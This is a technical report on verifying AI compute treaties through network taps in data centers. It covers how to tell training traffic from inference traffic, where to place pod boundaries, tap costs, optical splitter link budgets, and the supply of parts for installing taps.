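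*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese AI company Moonshot and Tsinghua University, reports that eight H200 GPUs processing 32,000-token prompts generated 60 gigabits of KV cache per second with the model MiniMax-M2.5, but only 2.6 with Ring-2.5-1T. Ring generates less because most of its layers keep a record that does not grow with the prompt. At these rates, 512 GPUs would generate between 170 gigabits and 3.8 terabits per second, or about 21 to 475 gigabytes. The gradient estimate of 134 gigabytes per second falls inside this range, so a verifier who knew only the volume on a link between prefill and decode servers could easily mistake legal inference for training. The direction of the traffic could help distinguish them, because the cache travels mostly one way while an all-reduce sends equal amounts both ways.

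Some of this traffic also reaches the storage network, because operators save the caches of earlier conversations and reload them when users continue. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's statistics for one day in February 2025, which list 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them already in a cache on disk. At 70 kilobytes per token, reading back the cached tokens' data would move 24 petabytes in a day, an average of 278 gigabytes per second for the whole service. DeepSeek's *open infra index* reports a peak of more than 40 gigabytes per second for a single server looking up caches in the company's storage system.

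### Loading the model

Each copy of a model must receive its weights before it can serve users. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-R1's weights are 1.34 terabytes, the same size as one set of 16-bit gradients. A brief measurement during loading would therefore show a transfer on the scale of training. Over a full day, however, a group of chips that loads the model once receives 1.34 terabytes, while a copy in training sends at least that much every 10 seconds, or 8,640 times a day.

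A strict limit on bandwidth would make loading a model impractical. At 1.44 megabytes per second, the weights would take almost 11 days to arrive. Scher and Thiergart calculate about 75 days for Llama 3.1 405B at 125 kilobytes per second, a limit they use as an illustration. Any rule based on the difference between gradient traffic and text traffic therefore needs an allowance for model loading.

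### Where to draw the boundary

The comparison between gradients and text holds only at a boundary that encloses a complete copy of the served model. Copies of a model can answer users independently, but copies in training have to combine their gradients. If each pod (a group of chips treated as one unit) contains everything a served copy needs, including its prefill servers, decode servers and stored caches, the heavy inference traffic stays inside the pod. Apart from model loads, little more than text then crosses the boundary.

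According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), such a pod would need at least 176 GPUs for DeepSeek's 2025 service, with 32 for a prefill unit and 144 for a decode unit. The example data center has 20,000 chips, enough for about 113 of these pods. If each GPU processed 10,000 tokens per second, a pod serving users would exchange about 3.5 megabytes of text per second. If the prover secretly trained the same model with one copy per pod, each pod would send about 2.7 terabytes per 10-second step.

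A smaller boundary would split the served model. A tap around a single eight-GPU decode server in DeepSeek's system would record about 170 gigabytes of expert traffic per second. This is more than the estimated one-way gradient traffic for an entire copy of the model, so the gap between training and inference would disappear. Sarbakysh and Moskvin could not observe this in their two-server experiments because their models were small enough to run on one or two GPUs.

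A boundary that is too large causes the opposite problem, because several copies of a model can train inside it and exchange gradients without crossing a tap. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 14 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, according to ezyang, or 9.4 terabytes in total. Activations need more memory. A pod of 176 Rubin GPUs has about 51 terabytes and could hold several copies. How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit. At 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip, the pod would need almost two years to reach 10²⁵ operations. Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one of Google's largest TPU pods. At the same speed per chip, a pod of 9,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 13 days.

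The verifier therefore has to choose a pod large enough for efficient inference but too small for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest 128 H100 GPUs for Llama 3.1 405B, the number that held each copy of the model during most of its training. The right size also changes with the hardware. LMSYS ran DeepSeek's model on GB200 GPUs, using 48 for decode and two to four for each prefill unit, so a pod of about 50 could do the job that took 176 H800s. If a treaty set the pod size as a fixed number of chips, the prover could soon have far more computing power per pod than inference requires.

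Some services would not fit inside one boundary. *Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes processing long prompts in one data center and generating the answers in another. In its case study, a model based on measured speeds predicts that 32 prefill GPUs would send the second site an average of 13 gigabits (about 1.6 gigabytes) of KV cache per second, over a thousand times the text estimate for 72 GPUs. For such a service, the verifier would need a separate allowance for traffic between the sites and a way to check that the link carries only KV caches.

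## Choosing which links to tap

Once the two states have agreed on what to verify and where to draw the boundary, the verifier must choose which cables to tap. North-south traffic is the easiest to cover because it passes through every level of the network on its way in or out, so taps at the top capture all of it. East-west traffic may never leave the level where it starts. A tap on the links between pods misses traffic between racks in the same pod, and a tap between racks misses traffic that stays inside a rack.

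Cankaya's note, last updated in April 2026, estimates the cost of taps at most of these levels. It assumes a unit of 256 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs in 32 servers, the design that xAI used for its Colossus 1 data center. Colossus 1 has 200,000 GPUs and cost about $9.3 billion, or roughly $12 million per unit. The estimates cover materials only, and leave out the physical security that keeps a prover from sending data around the taps. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) puts the materials for one such set of defenses, including enclosures, sensors and jammers, at less than 1% of the cluster's cost. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.)

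### The facility's edge

A tap at the edge captures users' prompts and the model's answers, the commands and scripts that start jobs, administrators' logins, and files moving in or out. Cankaya argues that perfect capture at the edge would in theory make all other taps unnecessary, because the prover has no other way to instruct the chips or collect their results. But an edge tap does not record the computation. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway would not directly stop a secret job from running, though it would make it hard to get the results out.

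The edge also has the fewest links, usually a handful of fibers leaving the building. Cankaya estimates that a 200,000-GPU facility serving language models at full capacity would exchange about 600 gigabits per second with the outside. At the same rate per chip, the 20,000-chip example would exchange about 60 gigabits per second. Cankaya had no data on what else crosses a real data center's edge, so the cost estimate for the larger facility allows for a hundred times as much traffic, or 60 terabits per second. Handling that would take about 150 FPGAs (chips that engineers can configure for a fixed task) at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, at $450 each. The total is $885,000, just under 0.01% of what Colossus 1 cost.

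The verifier can also put these devices further inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues suggest perhaps one per pod, because a single device for the whole facility would need a lot of memory to track every connection. This takes more devices, but it lets the verifier see which group of chips sent what.

### The storage network

Storage taps show which datasets the chips read, which model weights they load and which checkpoints they save. The checkpoints let the verifier link separate runs of the same model. Storage taps can also expose an undeclared model. They can't detect extra use of a declared model, because its weights are already on the chips.

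Keeping a full copy of this traffic would take at least as much storage as the data center has, so Cankaya would record only hashes and timestamps. The note gives two cost ranges, 0.3 to 0.5% of the facility's cost in the main text and 0.6 to 0.75% in an appendix. The listed prices help explain the difference. Each 256-GPU unit has 128 storage ports of 200 gigabits per second, but they are rarely all busy. DeepSeek's storage system, for example, peaks at about 40 gigabytes per second and averages about 3. Cankaya therefore shares the recording equipment among several units and sizes it for 12% of the installed capacity. That requires $15,000 to $30,000 of FPGAs and $20,000 to $30,000 of optical receivers per unit, which is 0.3 to 0.5% of the $12 million cost per unit.

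Some storage networks have no easily tapped type of fiber. For these, replacing the transceivers on one set of links would add about $40,000 per unit and bring the total close to the higher range. The appendix gives the higher range as the cost before this replacement, but the listed prices don't support that. Either way, the prover would have to avoid running all its storage links at full speed at once, because the shared equipment couldn't keep up.

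### Links between pods and between racks

When a training run spans several pods, its gradients cross the links between them, so these links provide the most direct evidence of an ordinary large training run. KV caches also cross these links if prefill and decode run in different pods.

Each 256-GPU unit in Cankaya's example has 256 of these links, each carrying 400 gigabits per second in each direction. Together they can carry about 205 terabits per second, far too much to store. Cankaya proposes splitting off some light from every link but recording only one randomly chosen link at a time. An optical switch that selects the link would cost $10,000 to $15,000, and a single FPGA could process a sample of 0.01% of the traffic, about 20 gigabits per second. Cankaya budgets $25,000 per unit for the switch, the FPGA and the remaining parts, or 0.2% of the unit's price.

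The prover can't predict which link the switch will select, and a single captured gradient is distinctive enough to check against the declared work. The same equipment might work for a verifier who only wants byte counts. Ordinary data-parallel training exchanges gradients at every step, so if the run occupies the whole pod, almost any link should show the bursts of traffic. A job on a few of the pod's chips would take longer to find.

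Taps between the racks of one pod also capture the traffic of models split across racks, such as pipeline transfers and, in clusters of smaller servers, expert-parallel exchanges. Tapping next to the racks involves many more links. At 144 scale-out ports per rack, the example's 278 racks have about 40,000 ports, and there are additional links between switches. Baker and colleagues estimate that each tap at this level would see traffic on the order of 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

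Cankaya estimates that tapping the optical levels of the compute network could add up to 1.5% to the facility's cost, mainly because short links often use cheaper fiber that is hard to tap. The verifier needs suitable fiber at only one level. Replacing the fiber and transceivers there would add about 1%, compared with about 0.1% if the buyer specified suitable ones from the start. For most data centers, Cankaya considers the links between the first and second layers of switches the lowest practical level for taps.

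If the example data center cost as much per GPU as Colossus 1, its price would be about $930 million. If these percentages also held for it, the edge taps would cost around $90,000, the storage taps $3 million to $7 million, and the compute taps $2 million to $14 million.

### Inside a rack or a TPU pod

The links inside a rack carry the most traffic but are the least accessible to the verifier. NVIDIA says that 5,000 copper cables connect the GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack, so the example data center would have about 1.4 million. Cankaya gives no price for tapping copper links because doing so would require the manufacturers' cooperation and at least a year of preparation.

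Google's TPU pods have the same problem on a larger scale. According to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, each TPU 8t chip has 19.2 terabits per second of bandwidth inside its pod and 0.4 terabits per second to other pods, a ratio of 48 to 1. Much of the pod's internal traffic travels over fiber, but Google sends both directions down the same strand, which makes the links unusually hard to tap.

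Cankaya's warning that a frontier training run could fit inside one of these pods has a counterpart for NVIDIA hardware: a future rack, the NVL576, could pretrain what counts as a frontier model today. But the name NVL576 has changed its meaning. In 2025 NVIDIA called a single rack of 144 GPUs the NVL576, because each GPU consists of four pieces of silicon, as heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains. NVIDIA now uses the name for a group of eight racks with 72 GPUs each. The single rack of 144 GPUs is now the NVL144, and The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) gives it the same speed as the 2025 design, 15 exaflops in 4-bit arithmetic. (An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second.)

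The table estimates how long each system would take to reach three amounts of training compute, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of the stated speed. The current rack's speed comes from Lockwood's notes on the Rubin GPU, and the 144-GPU rack's speed comes from DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. The figure for the eight-rack group assumes the same speed per GPU. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* gives the total for a pod of Ironwood chips, the generation before the TPU 8t. For the TPU 8t, Google Cloud states 121 exaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, and Gupta and Mugazambi report that 4-bit doubles the chip's throughput, so the table uses half that figure.

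| System | Chips | Exaflops, 8-bit | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | 1.2 | 8 months | 6.6 years | 33 years |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 rack (planned) | 144 | 5 | 58 days | 19 months | 8 years |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576, eight racks (planned) | 576 | 20 | 14 days | 145 days | 2 years |
| Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 42.5 | 7 days | 68 days | 11 months |
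| TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | 60 | 5 days | 48 days | 8 months |

The size of a frontier run in 2026 is uncertain because companies publish few figures. The research group Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

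By these standards, the warning about TPU pods is correct for many frontier models. An Ironwood pod, which Google already rents out, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks and match Grok 4's training compute in just under a year. The very largest runs may take too long on a single pod. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, and a run five times the size of Grok 4's would take even a TPU 8t pod more than three years.

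The warning about a single rack is too strong. The 144-GPU rack would need 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and NVIDIA does not plan to sell it before late 2027. But it would pass 10²⁵ in two months, so a treaty with a limit that low would have to cover activity inside a single rack. The eight-rack group would be a more serious gap, but its racks will exchange some of their traffic over fiber. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report in *Nvidia* that the group's optical parts will sit right beside the switch chips, which may leave little room for a tap.

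Such a run would be hidden only from taps on the compute network outside the rack or pod. The chips would still have to receive training data and instructions, and the finished weights would be of little use until the prover copied them or served them to users. Taps on the storage network and at the edge cover those steps, and Cankaya expects both to matter more as racks grow. A power meter could help too, because it would be suspicious for a pod to run at full power for ten weeks while sending out very few answers.

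### An inventory of every link

All these estimates assume that the taps cover every path. According to MIRI, taps must intercept all or almost all communication with the AI chips to be effective. The verifier therefore needs a list of every cable that leaves a server, a rack, a pod or the building, and inspectors who can check the list against the wiring. In the example, the racks alone have about 40,000 scale-out ports and 10,000 front-end ports. Newer designs lengthen the list. DataCenterNews describes an NVIDIA network that splits each server's connection into several independent paths, each with its own switches. If every 800-gigabit port became four 200-gigabit paths, the 40,000 scale-out ports would become 160,000 paths, and a tap on one of the four would miss the traffic on the other three.

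The verifier should tap slow links too. The management network normally carries little traffic, and Cankaya's diagrams omit it for simplicity. But at one gigabit per second, a single cable could carry all 1.34 terabytes of DeepSeek-R1's weights in about three hours. At five kilobits per second, MIRI calculates, a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak. The verifier can therefore tolerate leaks this slow through walls or power lines, but not an untapped network cable.

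Converged networks, in which several kinds of traffic share the same cables and switches, leave fewer links to tap but make each one harder to monitor. Google's TPU 8t racks, for example, use one network, Jupiter, to reach storage and other services, and another, Virgo, to reach other pods. A tap on the Jupiter links would record prompts, datasets and checkpoints together, so it would need enough capacity for the storage bursts even if the verifier only wanted the much smaller stream of prompts and answers. To separate that stream from the storage traffic, the verifier would have to rely on addresses and labels that the prover's own software assigns.

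Cankaya prefers separate cables because where a cable ends is better evidence than the address in a packet header. Replacing the switches could enforce the separation, but adding taps to the existing cables would disrupt the data center less. Where networks stay converged, the verifier should count all the bytes on every link, whatever traffic the link is supposed to carry. A second tap further along the same path can reveal traffic that takes an unexpected route.

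### The order of installation

Cankaya proposes starting at the edge, where taps are cheap and their parts easy to buy. Storage taps would follow over months or a year, and compute taps over several years unless governments treated the matter as urgent. The main bottlenecks are transceivers and the optical switches that select a link for recording. Cankaya estimates the world's stock of AI chips at 15 million H100 equivalents, growing to 100 million by 2027. With one switch for every 256 chips, the verifiers would need about 59,000 switches for the smaller stock and 390,000 for the larger. Manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023, and one forecast puts production at just over 50,000 in 2029. Edge taps for the smaller stock would need only about 11,000 FPGAs, even with the hundredfold allowance for extra traffic.

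A treaty that needs only the first stages could therefore take effect years earlier than one that depends on compute taps. The table gives the smallest set of capture points that could support each claim, assuming the inventory is complete.

| Claim | Smallest set of capture points | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| No large training run is under way, and no pod could finish one alone | Links between pods | Training that communicates rarely |
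| No large training run is under way, but a pod could finish one alone | Links between pods, storage and edge | Training inside a pod shows up only through its data, instructions and results |
| Total training stays below a limit | Links between pods, and storage | Training inside a pod, unless the prover declares it |
| Only declared workloads ran | Edge and storage, with recomputation | Secret work whose results have not left the building |
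| Only approved models ran | Edge and storage, with recomputation and tests of the models | Models whose answers never leave the building |

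## Copying traffic from optical and copper links

The best way to copy the traffic on a cable depends on the cable's material and speed, and on how much each side trusts the other's equipment. Using the prover's own switch costs little, but the prover could falsify the copy. A copy made by the verifier's device is better evidence, but the prover has to let that device connect to its network.

### Passive splitters

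Optical links send data as rapid changes in the brightness of a laser. In a passive splitter, the cores of two glass fibers run so close together that a fixed share of the light crosses from one to the other. A 90/10 splitter passes 90% of the light to the original receiver and diverts 10% to the verifier's recorder. In the recorder, a light sensor turns the signal back into bits, and a processor finds the packets, timestamps them, and counts, hashes or stores them. Most links use a separate fiber for each direction, and each fiber needs its own splitter.

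NEOX Networks sells splitters for links of up to 400 gigabits per second (400G). They have no power supply or network address, add no delay, and copy even damaged packets. Purely passive taps like these also benefit the prover because, as Cankaya notes, they give the verifier no way to slip corrupted data into a training run.

The recorder has to decode the signal to measure the traffic, even for a verifier who only wants byte counts. An Ethernet link keeps sending filler when it has no data, so a light meter behind the splitter would give the same reading for an idle link as for a busy one.

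### Inline devices

An active tap always adds some delay because it receives and forwards the whole signal. The delay hardly matters on links to the outside world, because a language model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. Throughput is not a serious obstacle either, since Cankaya cites an FPGA design that read packet headers at more than a terabit per second.

The main drawback is that the link fails if the device does. Cankaya estimates that a 256-GPU unit serving users could earn $100,000 a day, so the taps would have to be at least as reliable as the network. The prover also needs to know that the device does not alter its data. It can check this by placing its own splitters before and after the device and comparing the two copies.

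Inline devices are a poor choice for the links between GPUs. *Eliminating the GPU Tax*, a white paper from Niagara Networks, advises against ever using them there. It reports that losing 0.1% of packets can reduce the GPUs' useful work by over 15%, because the machines have to wait for one another. Niagara has a commercial interest because it sells monitoring equipment, but Cankaya also prefers passive taps for these links.

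### Records from the prover's own equipment

Switches can already copy every packet on one port to another port, where a recorder collects it. This is called port mirroring. A busy 400G link carries up to 800 gigabits per second in both directions combined, twice what a 400G mirror port can send, so the switch may drop some copies. Mirror ports may also leave out damaged packets, according to NEOX Networks.

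Flow counters produce much less data. The switch adds up the bytes for each port, or for each pair of sender and receiver, and reports the totals. With packet sampling, the switch forwards a small share of the packets, such as one in 10,000. At that rate, a full 400G link with 4,096-byte packets would yield about 1,200 sampled packets per second.

These methods need little more than a change of settings, but the prover controls both the settings and the software that reports the results. The verifier could still use the switch counters for broad coverage and check them with splitters. For instance, it could measure the traffic on one random link for a second and compare the total with the switch's count for the same second. The prover would not know in advance which counts the verifier would check.

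A programmable network card has its own processor for filtering, timing and copying packets. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya's account of a workshop on treaty verification, these cards are easier to experiment with than FPGAs but have weaker security properties. Cankaya also mentions an upcoming NVIDIA model that handles storage traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second. If the card sits in the prover's server, its records are only as trustworthy as the software the prover loads on it. The verifier could instead use such a card in its own recorder, behind a splitter.

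### Copper links

An electrical signal in a copper cable can't be split the way light can. At the speeds of current scale-up networks, about 224 gigabits per second per lane, the signal can lose up to 45 decibels in the cable, which leaves about 1/30,000 of its power. A tap therefore has to reconstruct the bits with the same elaborate processing that the intended receiver uses. Cankaya considers two places where a tap could do this.

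One place to copy traffic is the switch, where the data already exists as bits. A small circuit in the switch chip could copy a sample of the traffic to a monitoring port without delaying the original, but only the chip's maker, which for NVLink is NVIDIA, could add it. The verifier would also have to confirm that the circuit copies the traffic faithfully, since it would be part of the prover's switch.

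The other option is a retimer, a repeater that cleans up a weak signal and sends it on. A retimer already recovers the bits, but standard models don't output a copy, so their manufacturers would have to add a connection for it. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, and Cankaya expects more at 224 gigabits per second. Data going from one GPU to another through a switch would cross two retimers, adding at least 120 nanoseconds to a normal delay of under a microsecond. The example data center would also need retimers on about 1.4 million cables, which makes the modified switch look more practical.

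Baker and colleagues also mention tapping the connection between an AI chip and its memory. They consider any chip-level tap very difficult because NVLink is proprietary and manufacturers package the memory with the chip.

| Method | Added delay | Maximum speed | Who must cooperate | Does the prover's equipment make the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive splitter | None | 400G in products on sale; limited by the recorder above that | Operator | No |
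| Inline device | Some; adjustable | 400G and above with FPGAs | Operator | No |
| Port mirroring | Little or none | Speed of the mirror port | Operator | Yes |
| Flow counters and sampling | Little or none | Speed of the switch | Operator | Yes |
| Programmable network card | Some in the server; none behind a splitter | Up to about 800G | Operator, and possibly the card's maker | Yes in the server; no behind a splitter |
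| Modified copper switch | None | Speed of the switch; only a sample copied | Operator and switch maker | Yes, with a circuit that the verifier has checked |
| Retimer | About 60 ns or more each | 224 gigabits per second per lane | Operator and retimer maker | No, if the verifier controls the retimer |

### A link budget for a 400G splitter

A splitter works only if both the original receiver and the recorder get enough light. Engineers measure losses of light in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which successive losses add. A part that passes a fraction f of the light loses −10 log₁₀(f) dB, so halving the light is a loss of about 3 dB. They measure absolute power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt.

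A 400G DR4 link, for example, uses four single-mode fibers in each direction, each carrying a quarter of the data. The core of a single-mode fiber is so narrow that light can take only one path. Cisco specifies that its DR4 transmitter sends an average of at least −2.9 dBm per fiber and that the receiver needs at least −5.9 dBm, so the fiber, connectors and any splitter can lose no more than 3 dB in total. A proposal to the Ethernet standards committee, IEEE 802.3 (2015), gives the same allowance.

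NVIDIA gives a maximum loss of 0.35 dB at the connector plus 0.0004 dB per meter for one of its single-mode cables. A 100-meter link through two patch panels has four connections. Cankaya allows up to 0.2 dB for imperfections in the splitter and 0.1 dB for two fusion splices, which join fibers by melting their ends together.

| Item | 90/10 splitter | 95/5 splitter |
|---|---|---|
| Loss allowance | 3.00 dB | 3.00 dB |
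| Fiber, 100 meters | 0.04 dB | 0.04 dB |
| Four connections | 1.40 dB | 1.40 dB |
| Light diverted to the recorder | 0.46 dB | 0.22 dB |
| Imperfections and splices | 0.30 dB | 0.30 dB |
| **Remaining margin** | **0.80 dB** | **1.04 dB** |
| Margin with two connections | 1.50 dB | 1.74 dB |
| Signal at the recorder | −10.3 to −7.3 dBm | −13.3 to −10.3 dBm |

The live link still works in every case, but sometimes with little margin. Cankaya counts a margin of 1.5 dB or more as feasible and 0.5 to 1.5 dB as marginal. By that standard the link with patch panels is marginal with either splitter, although Cankaya's summary calls both feasible. Ready-made taps lose more signal. Precision Optical Technologies' *Terminal Access Points* lists a loss of up to 1.2 dB for a 90/10 single-mode splitter, which would reduce the margin with patch panels to 0.36 dB. Gigamon's *G-TAP M Series TAP Module Specifications*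 lists 2.8 dB for a 70/30 tap with the type of connector that DR4 uses, and 4.3 dB for a 50/50 tap, which would exceed the allowance by itself.

The receiver can detect weaker light than the 3 dB limit suggests, but the extra margin is reserved for penalties such as those from reflections. *Supporting presentation to comment #I-15 to D3.0 of P802.3df* (Stassar, 2023) puts this allocation at 3.5 dB for 500-meter links. A splitter that used part of it would leave the link with less protection against errors.

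Links also vary in how much light they receive. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers in which some links received much less than most, and concludes that even a 0.5 dB loss would noticeably raise the failure rate across many links. ICT Today (2026) warns that 400G and 800G links have no margin for extra loss, so a dusty connector can cut off a group of machines. The verifier would have to measure each link before installing a splitter and have the weak ones repaired. This would be a large job. If the example data center used DR4 between pods, with one link per GPU as in Cankaya's design, its 20,000 links would need 160,000 splitters, one for each fiber.

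### Light at the recorder

The last row of the table covers the harder half of the problem. It uses Cankaya's figures for a typical transmitter, 0 to 3 dBm per fiber, and assumes that the splitter is right beside the transmitter. Cankaya's figures and the receiver sensitivities below measure the difference between the brightest and darkest signal levels, which can differ from Cisco's average-power figures by a decibel or more.

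An ordinary transceiver would not be sensitive enough. A long-reach 400G model from Juniper needs a signal of up to −6.8 dBm, slightly more than even a strong transmitter delivers through a 90/10 splitter. Researchers have built a specialized receiver that works down to −9.7 dBm. With a 90/10 splitter, the signal would be anywhere from 0.6 dB below that limit to 2.4 dB above it, depending on the transmitter. With a 95/5 splitter, it would always be too weak.

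Avalanche photodiodes, which multiply the current internally, can detect weaker light. Cankaya mentions a commercial transceiver with these sensors that works down to −12.1 dBm. That is sensitive enough for a 90/10 splitter, with at least 1.8 dB to spare, but it is enough for a 95/5 splitter only if the transmitter is fairly strong. A weaker signal would need an optical amplifier, which adds cost and bulk. The verifier therefore has to choose between a 95/5 splitter, which is safer for the prover's network, and a 90/10 splitter, whose output is easier to read.

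A different type of single-mode link, FR4, would be simpler to tap. It sends its four signals as different colors of light through one fiber in each direction, so a link needs two splitters instead of eight. Cisco also allows an FR4 link to lose 4 dB instead of 3.

### Multimode and two-way fibers

Many short links inside a pod use multimode fiber, which has a wider core and works with cheaper lasers. Cisco's 400G multimode link reaches only 50 meters and can lose no more than 1.9 dB. At Cankaya's figure of 3 dB per kilometer, 50 meters of fiber loses 0.15 dB, and four connections lose another 1.4 dB. That leaves 0.35 dB, less than the roughly 0.52 dB that even a 95/5 splitter needs. With two connections, the splitter would fit with just over 0.5 dB to spare.

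Even then, the recorder would receive very little light, and Cankaya knows of no suitable amplifier for the wavelength these links use. Profitap sells a 50/50 tap for an older type of 400G multimode link, but it loses up to 4.2 dB, more than twice the loss that Cisco's link allows. Replacing the transceivers and fiber with single-mode versions at one level of the network is more dependable. Cankaya also suggests an electronic adapter between the transceiver and its socket that would copy the data before the transceiver converts it to light, but considers this speculative.

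Google's TPU pods pose a different problem because both directions share a single strand of fiber. Other single-fiber links give each direction its own wavelength, and Profitap explains that a standard tap can't separate the directions properly even then. Google uses the same wavelength both ways, so filtering by wavelength wouldn't help. Precision Optical Technologies sells splitters for single-fiber links, which suggests that separating the directions may be possible. But Google's links have almost no light to spare for a tap, because they lose much of it in the circulators that separate the directions at each end and in the optical switches along the way. Replacing these links with ordinary two-fiber links would double the number of optical switch ports the pod needs, unless faster transceivers reduced the number of links.

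### Sampling links at random

Cankaya's plan to record one randomly chosen link between pods at a time relies on an optical switch, which redirects light without converting it into an electrical signal. The splitters on all the links divert the same amount of light whether or not anyone is recording, so the prover can't tell from its own network which link the verifier has selected.

A 0.01% sample of a 256-GPU unit's 204.8 terabits per second is about 20.5 gigabits per second. A single link can carry about 20 times as much in one direction, so with the link at full speed, the processor could handle only about 51 milliseconds of its traffic each second. At 2.56 gigabytes per second, the sample would still fill a one-terabyte drive in six and a half minutes, so the recorder would keep only hashes or a few selected pieces.

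Such a small sample can detect a training run quickly. Suppose the run exchanges gradients for 0.2 seconds of every 10-second step, and each second the verifier selects a new link and records it for 51 milliseconds at a random moment. If the run uses all 256 links, each recording has about a 2.5% chance of overlapping an exchange, and the chance of at least one overlap reaches 95% after about two minutes. If only one link carries the traffic, reaching 95% takes about eight and a half hours. Both times are short for a run that lasts weeks, though training that communicates rarely would take much longer to find.

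A DR4 link complicates this design because it spreads its data over four fibers, so a switch that selected one fiber would receive only a quarter of the signal. The verifier would need four switches working together or a different link type, such as FR4. Cankaya lists this problem among the unresolved technical questions.

A verifier who needs only traffic metadata could record more with the same equipment. Niagara Networks suggests keeping only the first 128 to 256 bytes of each packet, which include the headers. With 4,096-byte packets, that would reduce a full 400G stream to 12.5 to 25 gigabits per second, so one processor could record a link's packet headers almost continuously.

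### The stock exchange precedent

The German stock exchange captures every packet on its order-entry network at three points, with timestamps accurate to a nanosecond, according to Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025). The exchange uses the records to diagnose faults and check how often one order overtakes another on the way to the trading system.

Lohr and Neusüß (2019) report in *Understanding an ultra-fast market through ultra-accurate time synchronization* that the exchange was recording more than 260 order-entry lines individually, through over 500 capture ports on more than 60 devices. It synchronized the devices' clocks with White Rabbit, a system first developed at CERN, because the usual synchronization method varied by up to 60 nanoseconds. Arista, which supplied 60 of the devices, reports that the exchange installed them over six months. Each contains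 an FPGA and 32 gigabytes of memory, which lets it hold sudden bursts of traffic without losing packets.

An AI data center has far more traffic to record than the exchange. The exchange's lines run at 10 gigabits per second, so 500 ports could take in at most about 5 terabits per second. A single 256-GPU unit can produce 40 times as much. The 32 gigabytes of memory would hold almost 26 seconds of traffic from one full 10-gigabit line, but only 0.64 seconds from one direction of a 400G link. Complete capture of this kind is realistic for the data center's outside links, but the links between GPUs need sampling.

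Cankaya points out that financial regulators demand complete records because traders may try to hide what they do. But Deutsche Börse owns the taps, the switches and the records, while the verifier would have to install its taps in a building owned by the party it is checking. The exchange is therefore a stronger precedent for the recording technology than for its security against a hostile operator.

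### Faster links and co-packaged optics

Newer links double the signaling speed on each fiber, which makes a weak copy harder to read. The best receiver without internal amplification that Cankaya found for this speed needs a signal of at least −4.8 dBm, about 5 dB more than the slower receiver. If the transmitters are as strong as today's, the copy from a 90/10 splitter would be 2.5 to 5.5 dB too weak. To make up the difference, the splitter would have to divert 18% to 35% of the light, which would weaken the live signal by about 1.2 to 2.2 dB. Cankaya therefore expects 1.6-terabit (1.6T) links to need amplifiers.

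The loss allowance for the live link might not shrink in future generations. For one type of link in the draft 1.6T standard, a comment to IEEE 802.3 gives a total budget of 7.7 dB, of which 3.7 dB is for signal penalties. That leaves 4 dB for the fiber, connectors and any splitter. A June 2026 presentation to IEEE 802.3 lists the loss allowance for the generation after that as an open question. According to the presentation, transmitters cannot become much stronger. Governments that want future links to be tappable could ask the committee to reserve about half a decibel for a splitter while the question is still open.

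Co-packaged optics move the conversion between electrical signals and light from a removable transceiver into the same package as the switch chip. Inspectors can still put a splitter on the fiber wherever they can reach it. But nobody could swap the transceiver for a stronger or single-mode version, or insert an electronic adapter behind it, so if a switch's optics were unsuitable for taps, the whole switch would have to be replaced. However, it helps the verifier that the industry is moving to single-mode fiber at every level that doesn't use copper, because multimode fiber is reaching its limits at these speeds.

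### The supply of parts

Splitters are simple, and manufacturers already make them in large numbers. China Mobile alone planned to buy about 200 million between 2025 and 2027. Cankaya estimates that covering the storage and compute networks of the world's projected 2027 stock of AI chips would take about 125 million. That estimate counts one splitter per link, but DR4 links would need eight.

Transceiver supply is a tighter constraint wherever existing links are unsuitable for taps. Replacing the transceivers at one level of both networks would take about 37 million units for Cankaya's smaller estimate of the chip stock, and 250 million for the larger. About 71 million 800G and 1.6T transceivers are forecast to be produced in 2026, so replacing 250 million would take three and a half years of output at that rate. AI companies are also reserving supply. ComSoc Techblog's *AOI’s Multi-Year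 Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes* reports that the manufacturer Applied Optoelectronics has agreed to supply an unnamed data center company with 800G transceivers and lasers from December 2026 to December 2030.

Optical switches may be less scarce than the production figures indicate. Those figures cover switches for data center networks, which connect many inputs to many outputs, while a tap only needs to select one fiber out of 256. Cankaya also thinks low demand, more than any technical barrier, has kept production small. He notes that one research firm raised its forecast for the 2029 market by about 40% within a year.

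## Telling training from inference and scientific computing by traffic pattern

The taps give the verifier byte counts, timestamps and perhaps packet headers, from which the verifier has to work out what kind of job produced the traffic. Volume alone is often not enough, because serving a large model can also produce heavy traffic. A classifier (software that sorts recordings into categories) can combine volume with other traffic features.

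### Features of the traffic

Sustained volume is the average traffic over minutes or hours. It is most useful on links between pods that each hold a complete copy of the model.

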